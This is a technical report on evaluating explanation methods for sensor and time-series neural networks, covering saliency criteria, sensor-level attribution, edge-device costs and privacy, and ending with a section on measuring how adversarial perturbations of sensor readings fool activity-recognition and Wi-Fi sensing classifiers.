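### Five criteria and no consistent winner

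In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) tested nine explanation methods on six real classification datasets, using two convolutional networks. They had no ground truth for the explanations, so they rated them by five criteria. Three of the methods in the table are new to this report. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as it passes gradients back through the network, Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM, and Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values with a version of LIME.

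| Criterion | Test | Good results | Poor results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does removing the highest-ranked readings change the output? | Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
| Sanity | Does the map change when random numbers replace the network's weights? | Gradient, integrated gradients, LIME, Kernel SHAP | LRP, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM |
| Sensitivity to class | Do the most and least likely classes get different maps? | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients, guided backpropagation |
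| Robustness | Does the map stay similar after a small change to the input? | LRP, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, Kernel SHAP | Gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME |
| Stability | Do windows of the same class get similar maps? | Guided Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad, LIME, Kernel SHAP |

No method did well on every criterion. Guided Grad-CAM was among the best on faithfulness, robustness and stability, but its maps often stayed similar when Löffler and colleagues randomised the network as a sanity check. A map that hardly depends on what the network learned cannot explain its decisions, even if the map looks stable. Löffler and colleagues therefore advise checking faithfulness and sanity first.

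Passing these two checks is weak evidence that an explanation is correct. On one dataset, random maps scored 0.57 for faithfulness, which Löffler and colleagues consider relatively high. Random maps also pass the sanity check because they differ each time they are generated, so this check can only identify bad methods.

The faithfulness results also depended on how Löffler and colleagues removed the readings. Grad-CAM did best when they removed single readings in order of importance, but scored comparatively low when they removed a continuous stretch around the most important reading. Removing a continuous stretch suits events whose evidence lies in one stretch, such as a fall, but can miss evidence spread across the whole window.

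The techniques used to prevent overfitting could also strongly affect how faithful a network's saliency maps were, even when its accuracy stayed nearly the same. Engineers who compare two explanation methods should therefore use the same trained network for both.

A sixth criterion, localisation, is whether high scores fall inside the stretch of signal that people labelled. Löffler and colleagues tested it using a network that labels every time step of data from an electric screwdriver with a nine-channel motion and magnetic sensor. Grad-CAM's scores matched the labelled stretches almost perfectly, while most other methods produced noisy maps. Grad-CAM has an advantage on this test because its coarse, smooth maps cover long stretches. A recurrent network trained on the same data was slightly more accurate (85% against 83%), but no method worked reliably on it.

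### Patterns that have no position

All tests based on a mask assume that the evidence has a position in the window. In *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series* (2023), Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi examined evidence that has no such position, such as the dominant frequency or the trend. They call these properties latent features because they belong to the signal as a whole. On recurrent and convolutional networks, they tested integrated gradients, Kernel SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its value for a reference input.

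The four methods systematically failed to reveal latent features. Schröder and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients and DeepLIFT could reveal them if redesigned. In a longer version of the study, they added a real predictive-maintenance dataset with known latent patterns, which makes the problem directly relevant to machine sensors.

Even mathematically correct attribution scores over time reveal little about a steady vibration, so this failure does not mean that the scores are wrong. Precision and recall cannot test these scores, because every reading contains the vibration. The mask would be 1 everywhere, and any explanation would have a precision of 1. Engineers can instead calculate attribution scores over frequency and compare them with a list of informative frequencies, as Vielhaben and colleagues did with their artificial signals.

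### Results that depend on the class and the replacement value

Most removal tests report one average for the whole dataset, which can hide large differences between windows. Suppose one explanation method lowers the network's confidence by 0.4 in every window, while another lowers it by 0.8 in half the windows and not at all in the rest. Both average 0.4, but an engineer can rely on the first much more. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) proposes examining the full distribution of these drops as well as the average.

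Differences between classes can make explanations especially hard to test. Baer and colleagues studied these differences using eight artificial datasets, each with a single channel of 150 readings. They added a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend to random noise. Compared with class 0, the pattern in class 1 was twice as strong in four datasets and twice as long in the other four, lasting 60 readings instead of 30. Running may similarly look like a stronger version of walking in the wearable's data.

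Two convolutional networks were trained on each of eight datasets, and their outputs were explained with the gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion. Fifteen of the 16 networks were at least 90% accurate. Averaged over networks and methods, explanations of class 1 scored better than those of class 0 in the comparison with ground truth on seven of the eight datasets. In the removal test, explanations of class 0 scored better on six. The average rank correlation between the two tests was low, ranging from −0.18 to 0.29 across datasets and classes.

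Changing the value that replaces the removed readings can reverse the result. The table shows the scores for integrated gradients on one network, using the dataset whose classes differ in trend length.

| Test | Class 0 (short trend) | Class 1 (long trend) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with ground truth | 0.208 | 0.306 |
| Removal, random noise as replacement | 0.259 | 0.135 |
| Removal, zeros as replacement | 0.066 | 0.404 |

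The same explanations seem better for class 0 with noise but much better for class 1 with zeros. This is only one of 48 combinations of dataset, network and method, and the reversal does not occur in all of them.

Some of the disagreement may come from the design of the tests. Baer and colleagues removed as many readings as the pattern contained, so in four datasets they removed 30 readings for one class and 60 for the other. The ground truth also covers the whole pattern, although a network can recognise a level shift from its edges alone. They suspect this is why both tests gave fairly low scores on level shifts. If they are right, an explanation that marks only the edges would be faithful but have low recall.

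For real sensor data, where only removal tests are available, engineers should calculate the results separately for each activity or fault and use at least two different values to replace the removed readings. If an explanation method scores best for only one activity, or only when the replacement value is zero, that is not evidence that it is better in general.

### The same method in different software

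A test of an explanation method also tests the particular program that implements it. Peter and colleagues compared five explanation methods across two software libraries, using a network that detected a heart condition with 97% accuracy. Four methods gave identical explanations in both libraries when the settings matched. Integrated gradients, which ran through the package Captum in one library and Zennit in the other, did not.

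The disagreement described in the section on gradients appeared in every recording, with the rank correlation between the two versions never exceeding 0.5. The versions agreed somewhat more on the highest scores. Peter and colleagues took the top 5% of readings from each version and divided the number of readings on both lists by the number on at least one, which gave an average of 0.26. This means that about four in ten readings on one list were also on the other, far more than the one in twenty expected by chance.

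Peter and colleagues do not identify the cause of the difference. Until someone does, a published result for "integrated gradients" may apply only to the software that produced it. They could compare only one evaluation metric across libraries, and its values agreed.

### Faithful explanations and useful ones

None of these tests measures whether an explanation helps anyone. Löffler and colleagues distinguish functional metrics, which a computer calculates, from tests with people, which measure how quickly people understand an explanation or what they think of it. Tests with people cost more, and people may like an explanation that is not faithful to the model.

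A network might learn a shortcut, such as detecting damaged bearings from a building's background hum. A faithful explanation would highlight the hum, which a technician may dismiss as nonsense. The technician would find it much more convincing if the explanation highlighted the bearing's impacts, but that explanation would be unfaithful and would conceal the shortcut. An explanation can also be faithful but useless, such as a map of importance over time for a steady vibration.

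User studies with sensor data would have to measure what people do with an explanation. The user studies described earlier used share prices and medical data, and none tested whether explanations help people notice when a model is wrong about a sensor signal.

A direct test would be to give technicians a mix of correct and false alarms, explain some of them, and count how many false alarms the technicians catch. Some of the explanations should be misleading. If technicians trust the alarms equally with good and bad explanations, the explanations increase their confidence without improving their judgement.

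## Explaining models in sensor networks and on small devices

A technician who gets an alarm from a building with 50 sensors needs to know which sensor or room to check first. A saliency map with thousands of scores does not show this directly. Sensors in a network also overlap in what they measure, send readings at different times and fail independently, all of which affects the explanation.

### One score per sensor

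The simplest way to score a sensor is to add up the scores of its readings. If $G_s$ is the set of readings from sensor $s$ and $\phi_{t,c}$ is the attribution of one reading, the sensor's score is

$$\Phi_s = \sum_{(t,c)\in G_s}\phi_{t,c}.$$

With integrated gradients, these sums still add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. However, positive and negative scores can cancel, so a sensor with scores of 0.4 and −0.4 gets a total of zero, the same as a sensor the network ignores. Adding absolute values avoids this but no longer shows whether the sensor raised or lowered the output.

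Another way is to treat each sensor as one part of the input and hide all its readings together. With Shapley values, this can give a different result from scoring each reading and adding up the scores for each sensor. Suppose sensor A sends two readings per window and sensor B sends one, and the network raises an alarm if any of the three is high. If all three are high, each reading scores ⅓, so A gets ⅔ and B gets ⅓. Scoring whole sensors instead gives each ½. A scores higher in the first calculation only because it sends readings more often. Hiding whole sensors is therefore better for deciding which sensor to inspect or remove. Computing exact Shapley values for whole sensors takes 1,024 runs of the network for 10 sensors and about a million for 20.

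### Sensors that measure the same thing

Correlated sensors share credit, which can make an important quantity look unimportant. Suppose a cold room has ten thermometers and one humidity sensor. The network adds 1 to its output if any thermometer detects warmth and 0.2 if the air is humid. When the room is warm and humid, each thermometer has a Shapley value of 0.1 and the humidity sensor has 0.2. The humidity sensor ranks first, although temperature contributes five times as much. Treating the ten thermometers as one group gives temperature a value of 1 and humidity a value of 0.2.

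Correlation also makes masking less reliable, because hiding one thermometer while the other nine still show warmth creates an unrealistic input. Kundu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Human Activity Recognition*, review two studies, one using scalp electrodes and the other motion sensors, in which LIME's explanations varied because channels were correlated.

A sensor can have a high importance score even if it isn't near the physical fault. Vibration travels through a machine's frame, so the clearest evidence of a damaged bearing may come from a sensor some distance away.

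### Sensors that stop sending

Sensors in a network rarely fail at the same moment, so a table with one column per sensor soon has gaps. *SERT* (Shoari Nejad, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) instead represents each reading as a triplet of time, variable and value. A missing reading has no triplet, so nobody has to estimate it, and an attribution method cannot give a score to an estimated value.

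Their software converts the three parts of triplet $i$ into vectors and adds them to get $e_i$. The SERT model passes these vectors through a transformer. A simpler model, SST-ANN, leaves out the transformer and forecasts variable $k$ as a sum:

$$\hat y_k = b+\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i, \qquad c_i = W_{ik}^{\top}e_i.$$

Here $N$ is the number of readings, $W_{ik}$ holds learned weights, and $c_i$ is the contribution of reading $i$. To measure the importance of a variable, Shoari Nejad and colleagues average the contributions of its readings. They then divide the absolute value of this average by the total for all variables.

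The contributions are exact but harder to interpret than they look. The vector $e_i$ includes the variable's name and the time, so even a reading with a normal value contributes something. If the reading is missing, that contribution disappears and the forecast shifts. Averaging can also hide a variable with strong effects in both directions.

Shoari Nejad and colleagues tested both models on hourly measurements from Dublin Bay, forecasting seven hours ahead. The table shows some of the models' errors alongside those of a naive forecast that repeats the latest value.

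| Variable | Naive forecast | SERT | SST-ANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolved oxygen | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Turbidity (cloudiness of the water) | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Water level | 1.87 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Water temperature | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.45 |

SST-ANN's forecasts of dissolved oxygen are nearly as good as SERT's, but its temperature forecasts have more than twice the error of the naive forecast. Shoari Nejad and colleagues used SST-ANN to compare how four variables affect forecasts of turbidity, dissolved oxygen and salinity. Temperature was the most important, followed by rainfall. This ranking is weak evidence for turbidity, because SST-ANN barely beats the naive forecast there. The ranking also does not explain SERT, which may use the variables differently.

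### Sensors as nodes in a graph

A graph neural network represents a sensor network as nodes joined by edges. Usually each node is a sensor, and an edge joins two sensors that are close together, lie on the same pipe or tend to change together. Each node has a vector that describes its sensor's readings, and the network updates this vector with messages from neighbouring nodes. A simple update rule is

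$$h_i' = h_i+\sum_{j\to i}W\,[h_j,\,a_{ji}],$$

where $h_i$ is the vector of node $i$, $a_{ji}$ describes the edge from node $j$ to node $i$, and $W$ is learned. After two rounds of messages, each node also has information from its neighbours' neighbours.

An explanation can therefore score edges as well as sensors. GNNExplainer, a widely used method from 2019, looks for a small part of the graph, $G_S$, that is enough to preserve the prediction. Formally, it maximises the mutual information

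$$H(Y)-H(Y\mid G_S),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty about the output $Y$. The first term is fixed, so the method looks for the part of the graph that leaves the least uncertainty. In practice it learns a mask, and like the masks for time series described earlier, this can keep one of two redundant sensors and dismiss the other. A high score for an edge means that the network used messages between two sensors. It does not show that one sensor's surroundings physically affect the other's.

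Fiori, Mor and colleagues (2025), in *GNN-XAR*, adapted GNNExplainer to smart homes with motion, door and pressure sensors. Their nodes are mostly events instead of sensors. The software converts each six-minute window into a graph as follows:

1. It creates a node each time someone opens or closes something, such as a fridge, and a node for each period in which a motion sensor is active.
2. It joins consecutive events from the same sensor. It also joins events from two different sensors if neither sensor produced another event in between. Each edge stores the time that passed.
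3. It adds one "super-node" per sensor, which collects information from all of that sensor's events. The classifier uses only the super-nodes, so its input always has the same size.

GNNExplainer normally masks node features as well as edges. Here the main feature is the sensor's identity, and halving an identity makes no sense. Fiori and colleagues therefore mask only edges and score each event by the edge to its super-node. This may miss part of an event's effect, because two rounds of message passing can also carry its information through another event to a different super-node.

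The results vary between runs, so the software averages several of them. It then selects the highest-scoring group of events and edges and turns the longest path through them into a sentence. In one example, the generated explanation was that the model predicted meal preparation because the resident was near the fridge and then opened it several times.

Fiori and colleagues compared GNN-XAR with DeXAR, which converts sensor data into images and, in this test, used LIME to explain the predictions. On recordings from two homes, GNN-XAR was slightly better at recognising activities, with average F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.81 against 0.77 and 0.92 against 0.90. They then used a language model to choose the better explanation for up to 30 windows per activity, and it picked GNN-XAR's in 80% of cases for one home and 69% for the other.

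These preferences are weak evidence that the explanations are correct. The language model compared only the sentences, so it could not check whether they matched the network's calculations, and the test left out wrong predictions. DeXAR did better on sleep in one of the homes. Fiori and colleagues suspect that small movements in bed triggered several bedroom sensors, which GNN-XAR described as movement from one place to another. The method also assumes that the resident lives alone, but both homes had regular visitors, and the sentences would attribute their actions to the resident.

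### A cold room with 5,400 apples

In *Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning*, Taguta, Nturambirwe and Nyirenda (2026) explained a model while it ran on live sensor data. They placed two wireless devices in an experimental cold room in South Africa that held 54 crates of about 100 apples each. One device measured temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide and light, and the other measured vibration. Both sent readings every five minutes to a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer. A recurrent network on this computer forecast the next temperature, and the software calculated SHAP values only if the forecast fell outside −0.5 to 1 °C.

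After two weeks, the researchers moved half the apples to another room and deliberately disturbed the temperature there. By 18 June 2026, the system had completed 5,619 prediction cycles with an average error of 0.2 °C, although it had difficulty predicting sudden spikes. They analyzed the explanations for 631 predicted temperature problems, about 11% of the cycles. Humidity and the previous temperature appeared most often among the top three inputs, while carbon dioxide, light and vibration mattered little.

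The system nevertheless needed the vibration sensor. The software waited for a vibration reading before making each forecast, so if that sensor failed, forecasts stopped even when the temperature sensor still worked. An engineer who removed the vibration sensor because of its low SHAP values would have stopped the forecasts too. SHAP values describe only the network's calculation, not the software around it.

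Four faults, including an empty battery and a broken power cable, stopped the forecasts for 79.1 hours in total. Operators get no explanation during such a gap, so they need a separate warning that a sensor has stopped sending data.

### Who reads the explanations

Taguta and colleagues suggest using the SHAP results to decide which quantities to monitor and to build a simpler model. They do not report that anyone at the cold store acted on an explanation. Evidence from other applications is similarly limited.

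The clearest example of explanations having a practical effect comes from activity recognition. Kundu and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Benos and colleagues on people who work with robots in agriculture. SHAP showed that magnetometers on the torso contributed most to the model's predictions, and this guided the choice of sensor positions. The explanations were read by developers, and the model was a collection of decision trees rather than a deep network.

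Kundu and colleagues also describe a convolutional and recurrent network that uses muscle and motion sensors. Its developers shuffled the values of one input at a time and measured how much performance fell, which showed them which sensors mattered and helped them simplify the model. In both cases, explanations helped developers design a system. The review also discusses explanations for clinicians and caregivers, but the studies it describes mostly assess whether these explanations are coherent or match existing knowledge. It does not report how the explanations affected care.

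*Explainable sensor data-driven anomaly detection in Internet of Things systems* (Hussain and Perera, 2021) explains anomaly alarms from a deep network that monitors an industrial process. It uses two surrogate models, simpler models that imitate the network. A dashboard combines the explanation with historical logs for readers with different backgrounds. The logs could help an operator check whether a similar past alarm was false, but the abstract doesn't mention any test of whether operators made better decisions.

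The evidence for machine vibration is weaker still. *Explainable AI in IoT* (2025), a survey, gives a hypothetical example in which a system stops a conveyor belt and engineers need to know which readings caused the stop. As described earlier, Hahn and colleagues explained networks trained on real machine-tool vibration, but they measured the effects of masking and did not measure whether technicians found faults faster.

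| Application | Intended readers | Reported effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Activity recognition | Developers, clinicians, caregivers | Helped developers place sensors and simplify models |
| Anomaly detection (Hussain and Perera) | People with different backgrounds | None mentioned in the abstract |
| Environmental monitoring (SST-ANN) | Decision-makers and policy-makers | None |
| Cold storage | Cold-store operators | None so far, but suggestions for monitoring |
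| Machine vibration | Engineers and technicians | None in the studies covered here |

A useful study would record what operators planned to do before they saw the explanation, what they planned to do afterward, and whether the change was right.

### How much computing an explanation takes

The time available for an explanation depends on how often the model produces an output. Suppose the wearable's network takes 20 milliseconds (ms) to process a window. Computing exact Shapley values for its six channels takes 64 runs, or 1.28 seconds, which is exactly the interval between windows. The processor would never be idle, and any delay would make the explanations fall behind. Treating the accelerometer and the gyroscope as one input each takes only four runs, or 80 ms, but no longer shows which axis mattered. In the cold room, 64 runs at the measured 228 ms each would take less than 15 seconds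 of the five minutes between readings.

Gradient methods need fewer runs but more computation per run. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, the plain gradient takes 60 ms on the wearable. Integrated gradients with 50 steps then takes 3 seconds, longer than the exact Shapley values take, though it scores 768 readings instead of six channels. In the benchmark in *Time to Focus* (2022), gradient methods were much faster than sampled Shapley values when both scored every reading. One dataset with many channels took four times as long as all the other datasets combined.

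The backward pass also needs the activations from the forward pass. A convolutional layer with 64 filters and 128 time steps produces 8,192 activations, or about 33 kilobytes (kB) at four bytes each. During a normal prediction, the device can discard each layer's activations once it has computed the next layer. To compute a gradient, it usually has to keep every layer's activations or take extra time to recalculate some of them.

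*On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* (2026) reports that a small image network needed about 235 kB of memory for inference and 750 kB for training on an ESP32-S3, a cheap microcontroller. A gradient explanation of that network would probably need less than 750 kB, because it doesn't require updating the weights as training does.

Microcontroller chips with built-in neural accelerators may not solve this problem, because a chip that runs a forward pass quickly does not necessarily support a backward pass. *Benchmarking Ultra-Low-Power μNPUs* (2025) compares such chips by how fast they run inference and how much power and memory they use for it.

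### The resource–interpretability gap

*Next-Gen Explainable AI (XAI) for Federated and Distributed Internet of Things Systems* (Karras, Giannaros and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on explanations for the IoT published between 2018 and 2025. It finds that researchers often apply demanding explanation methods to small devices without accounting for delay, memory or energy, a problem it calls the "resource–interpretability gap". It proposes measures of computational complexity, memory use and the trade-off between privacy and usefulness.

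Some of their conclusions are too strong. They write that methods such as Kernel SHAP need thousands of model runs, which makes real-time explanations on edge devices infeasible. This is true when a model takes in hundreds of separate readings, but not when it uses only a few sensors or produces one output every five minutes. They also conclude that post-hoc explanation is the only viable option for accurate IoT systems, but the built-in alternatives they consider are mainly linear models and decision trees. Their argument does not rule out readable neural networks, such as the structured-effect network for engine life.

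Direct measurements of explanations on small hardware are scarce but not absent. The table separates them from figures for related tasks.

| Hardware | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4 (Taguta and colleagues) | SHAP explanation, measured | 195 ms, compared with 228 ms for inference |
| Cortex-M7 microcontroller | Class activation mapping, estimated | 27.6 kB of extra memory |
| ESP32-S3 microcontroller | Training instead of explanation, measured | 750 kB, compared with 235 kB for inference |
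| Raspberry Pi 5 | Forecast without explanation, measured | Under 1 joule or 991 joules, depending on the method |

In the cold room, average processor use rose from 1.89% in cycles without SHAP to 2.42% in cycles with it. The whole system, including the radio gateway, used about 2,500 joules (0.7 watt-hours) per prediction, almost all of it to keep the equipment switched on. At the system's average power of 8 watts, a 195 ms explanation would use only 1.6 joules, although the power may rise during the calculation. The software occupied 727 mebibytes of memory before SHAP started, so the test does not show that the same explanation would fit on a microcontroller.

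The Cortex-M7 figure comes from *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues, 2026), which compares 67 configurations of explanation methods for a network that classifies images of skin lesions. Class activation mapping had the best faithfulness score, 0.94, and the lowest estimated computation. A smaller variant needed 9 kB of memory, but with one setting it scored 0.05 for faithfulness, even though its maps were stable when the input changed. A developer who looked only at memory and stability could therefore choose an explanation with almost no information about the network. Dehghani and colleagues did not run the methods on the microcontroller itself.

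Class activation mapping would also fit in the wearable's memory, because the coarse map described earlier has only 16 scores. However, the scores do not separate the accelerometer's contribution from the gyroscope's.

Explaining a forecasting model that keeps a long memory of past readings can take much more energy than running it. *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge* (2026) reports that updating a forecast on a Raspberry Pi 5 took less than 1 joule when the model kept a fixed-size summary of the past, but 991 joules when it processed the same long history again. Masking an old reading invalidates the stored summary, so the model has to process the signal again from that point. If 64 masked versions each took 991 joules, one explanation would use about 17.6 watt-hours, roughly the capacity of a smartphone battery.

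Engineers should report how long an explanation takes, as well as the ratio of that time to prediction time. The ratio is about 0.86 in the cold room and 64 for the wearable's exact Shapley values. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), which measures explanations for detectors of attacks on IoT networks, warns that the ratio can be very large just because a prediction takes only microseconds.

### What is lost by using a server

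Sending the readings to a server removes most of the limits on computing, but the explanation then depends on an internet connection. When the cold room lost its connection for 22.4 hours, local forecasts continued, but a server-based system would have produced neither forecasts nor explanations.

The amount of data can also be a problem. The wearable produces 300 readings per second, or about 52 megabytes per day at two bytes each. Long-range, low-power radio like that in the cold room suits a few readings every five minutes, not a continuous stream of movement data.

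The server must also compute explanations from the same model that runs on the device. Developers often round a network's weights to compress it for a microcontroller. If the server uses the original network instead, its explanations may be wrong when the two versions give different outputs.

Privacy is often the largest loss when a server stores sensor data for later explanations. Continuous movement data can reveal when a person sleeps, works or is ill, and others could steal the stored data or use it for another purpose. Federated learning does not by itself protect readings that a device uploads for an explanation after training. Karras and colleagues found that only a minority of studies measure how privacy protection affects usefulness.

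An explanation calculated on the device can still reveal private information. "Leaving home" is already sensitive, and a sentence that lists the resident's movements through the house reveals more. Some methods also store other people's data. The cold-room system calculated SHAP values using 100 records from an earlier dataset, which is harmless because the data are about apples. On a wearable, those records could come from volunteers, and a counterfactual that copies part of a training window could show part of a volunteer's recording to the user.

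Explanations can also help an attacker find out whether a person's data was in the training set or reconstruct parts of that data. *Explainable AI in IoT* links the first risk to LIME and the second to Grad-CAM. But it also lists LIME among the methods that resist such attacks, so it does not reliably rank the methods. Adding random noise to protect the data makes the explanations less accurate.

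A reasonable compromise for the wearable is to calculate one score per sensor on the device and upload the scores only for important events, such as a suspected fall. The server would then receive two numbers per event instead of 768 readings. A developer who needs the full map could ask the wearer for permission to upload that one window.

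## How small changes to sensor readings mislead a model

An attacker can create adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that mislead a model, by changing sensor readings on the device, on the server or on the connection between them. To measure how vulnerable a model is, researchers have to define how small a change must be to count as slight, count how often such changes alter the model's output, and decide which changes a real attacker could make.

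### Perturbation budgets and norms

Let $x$ be a window with the correct label $y$, and let $\hat y(x)$ be the class that the network chooses. If $\delta$ holds the change to every reading, then $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example when

$$\hat y(x)=y,\qquad \hat y(x+\delta)\neq y,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the test allows. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_p$ defines how to measure the size of a change. Two norms are common:

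$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=\max_{t,c}|\delta_{t,c}|,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_{t,c}\delta_{t,c}^2}.$$

The maximum norm ($\infty$) limits the change to each reading separately, while the Euclidean norm (2) limits the overall size of the change. In the wearable's window of 768 standardised readings, a maximum-norm budget of 0.1 lets every reading move by up to a tenth of a standard deviation. If all of them move that far, the Euclidean norm of the change is $0.1\sqrt{768}\approx 2.77$. A Euclidean budget of 2.77 also allows this change, but it would let a single reading move by 2.77 standard deviations if the others stayed the same. Results under the two norms are therefore hard to compare.

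Studies of radio signals often give the Euclidean budget in decibels (dB), as the ratio of the signal's energy to that of the change:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2}.$$

A higher number of decibels means a smaller change. The change has 10% of the signal's energy at 10 dB, 1% at 20 dB and 0.01% at 40 dB.

### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of correctly classified windows whose label the attack changes. In a targeted attack, only a change to the class that the attacker wants counts as a success. Robust accuracy is the share of all windows that the network still classifies correctly under an untargeted attack. If $A$ is the clean accuracy, measured on unaltered data, then

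$$\text{robust accuracy}=A\,(1-\mathrm{ASR}).$$

Suppose the wearable's network classifies 190 of 200 windows correctly and an attack changes the label of 76 of those 190. The clean accuracy is 95% (190/200), the attack success rate is 40% (76/190) and the robust accuracy is 57% (114/200). Some studies calculate the attack success rate over all 200 windows instead, which counts the network's original mistakes as successful attacks.

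Both measures depend on the attack. If an attack fails, a better one might still succeed within the same budget, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value. The results also depend on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and can calculate its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples for a different model and tries them on the target.

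### Which changes a test should count

Most limits on how much an attack may change each reading come from image research, where a small change to every pixel is hard to see. A change of the same size can be obvious in a smooth signal. If an attack alternately adds 0.1 to and subtracts 0.1 from accelerometer readings taken at 50 Hz, it creates a jitter that repeats 25 times per second, much faster than a person's steps. Someone could notice this jitter in a plot of readings from a person standing still, and a simple filter could remove it before the data reaches the network.

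Sensor channels obey physical relations. For example, the axes of an accelerometer at rest have a combined magnitude of 1 g. If a device worn by a person standing still reads (0, 0, 1), changing the reading to (0, 0, 0.8) makes it physically impossible, although the change is only 0.2 g. If the strap slips and the device tilts, it might read (0.6, 0, 0.8), which is possible but about three times as large a change in the Euclidean norm. A limit only on the size of changes therefore allows the impossible reading and may exclude the realistic one, even though a slipped strap could also mislead the network.

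Finally, an attacker may control only some devices. Someone who has hacked a smart watch cannot alter the readings of a sensor on the ankle. If $H$ is the set of channels the attacker controls and $P$ is the set of physically possible windows, a more realistic test allows only the changes

$$\Delta(x)=\{\delta:\ \lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon,\ \ \delta_{t,c}=0\ \text{for}\ c\notin H,\ \ x+\delta\in P\}.$$

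The conditions that apply depend on where the attacker is. Someone who shakes a machine or transmits a radio signal can only change the readings in ways physics allows, but someone who has taken over the server can enter any numbers, which need to be plausible only if the software checks for that. It makes sense to report the result without the extra conditions as a worst case, along with a result under the relevant conditions for each kind of attacker the system is likely to face.

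### The first results, 2019 to 2022

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) carried out the first broad test. They attacked a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, on the 85 datasets of the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series. When each reading could change by at most 0.1, an attack that takes a single step along the gradient reduced accuracy by an average of 43.2%, and one that takes many small steps reduced it by an average of 56.89%. Accuracy fell on every dataset but one, where the network was right only 30% of the time before the attack.

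In one example, a small change to the measured light spectrum of coffee beans made the network label cheap Robusta as the more valuable Arabica. Datasets with short series were harder to attack. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues expected this because the limit on the size of the change applies to each reading, and a short series has fewer readings to change. A 10-second window may therefore be easier to attack than a 2-second one, even though longer windows often make activity recognition more accurate.

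In 2020, Belkhouja and Doppa studied adversarial examples for data from mobile and IoT devices. Early tests like this one generally assumed that the attacker could change every reading. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata dropped that assumption in *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors* (2022). Their network recognised 12 activities from devices on the chest, wrist and ankle. The attacker could see and change only the readings from the ankle device, which supplied 9 of the 23 channels, but knew the network and something about how the other sensors usually behave.

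When the attacker's knowledge was accurate, more than half of the attacks succeeded for every pair of true and desired activity. Attempts to make raised arms look like bending knees always succeeded, while attempts to make jogging look like running succeeded least often. Attacks succeeded less often when the attacker's knowledge came from recordings of only five or three other people. With three, attempts to make raised arms look like walking still often succeeded, but most attempts to make them look like jogging or jumping failed.

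A network with several devices can therefore be vulnerable through one of them. But hacking a device other than the ankle one might achieve less, because the ankle device gave better results overall than the wrist or chest device in a comparison of models that used one device each. Kurniawan and colleagues also did not require the altered readings to be physically possible or consistent with those from the wrist and chest.

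### Wi-Fi sensing and the effect of physical constraints

The most systematic evidence comes from a November 2025 evaluation of models that recognise people's movements from Wi-Fi signals. A Wi-Fi signal uses many narrow frequency bands, and a person moving through a room changes how strongly each band reaches the receiver. A network can learn to recognise activities from these changes without anyone wearing a sensor. In two of the datasets, each input window covers 3 antennas, 114 frequencies and 500 data packets, or 171,000 numbers.

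The detailed results cover six networks and three datasets. Two datasets, UT-HAR and NTU-HAR, contain activities such as walking and falling. In the third, NTU-HID, the network has to identify which of 14 people is walking. The table shows the average success rate of white-box attacks.

| Budget | UT-HAR (activities) | NTU-HAR (activities) | NTU-HID (identity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB (10% of the signal's energy) | 62.3% | 61.1% | 52.7% |
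| 20 dB (1%) | 55.8% | 44.6% | 34.4% |
| 40 dB (0.01%) | 5.7% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

At the two larger budgets, the standard deviations are between 37 and 46 percentage points, so these averages combine very different outcomes.

Activity recognition was more vulnerable than identification. The difference seems more modest in the detailed figures than in the study's abstract, which calls the resistance of identification "stark". On NTU-HAR and NTU-HID, which come from the same type of equipment, untargeted attacks succeeded almost equally often (61.3% and 57.4%). The gap was wider for targeted attacks (47.6% and 33.8%). One possible reason is that an attacker who needs one particular answer has a harder task with 14 people than with six activities.

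The evidence on model size is contradictory. According to the abstract, which mentions five architectures and four datasets, simple architectures were consistently more robust than higher-capacity sequence and vision models. The detailed results show the opposite for very small networks. Three networks with 28,800 to 82,000 weights were almost as accurate on clean data as three with 227,100 to 11.17 million, but attacks on the smaller networks succeeded more often on all three datasets (42.9% against 35.9% on UT-HAR, for example). The two statements appear to come from different versions of the study, because the numbers of models and datasets differ.

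The statements may be compatible, because a simple network is not always small. One of the larger networks, LeNet, has a simple convolutional design but 619,800 weights. The three small networks also share an encoder, which compresses the signal before a small classifier labels it, and this design may cause the weakness instead of the size. Transfer attacks support that explanation. At 20 dB, untargeted examples built for one small network fooled another 57.1% of the time, compared with 2.2% between the larger networks and at most 2.5% between the two groups. We can conclude only that more capacity does not guarantee robustness, and that a small network that is accurate on clean data may still be easy to fool.

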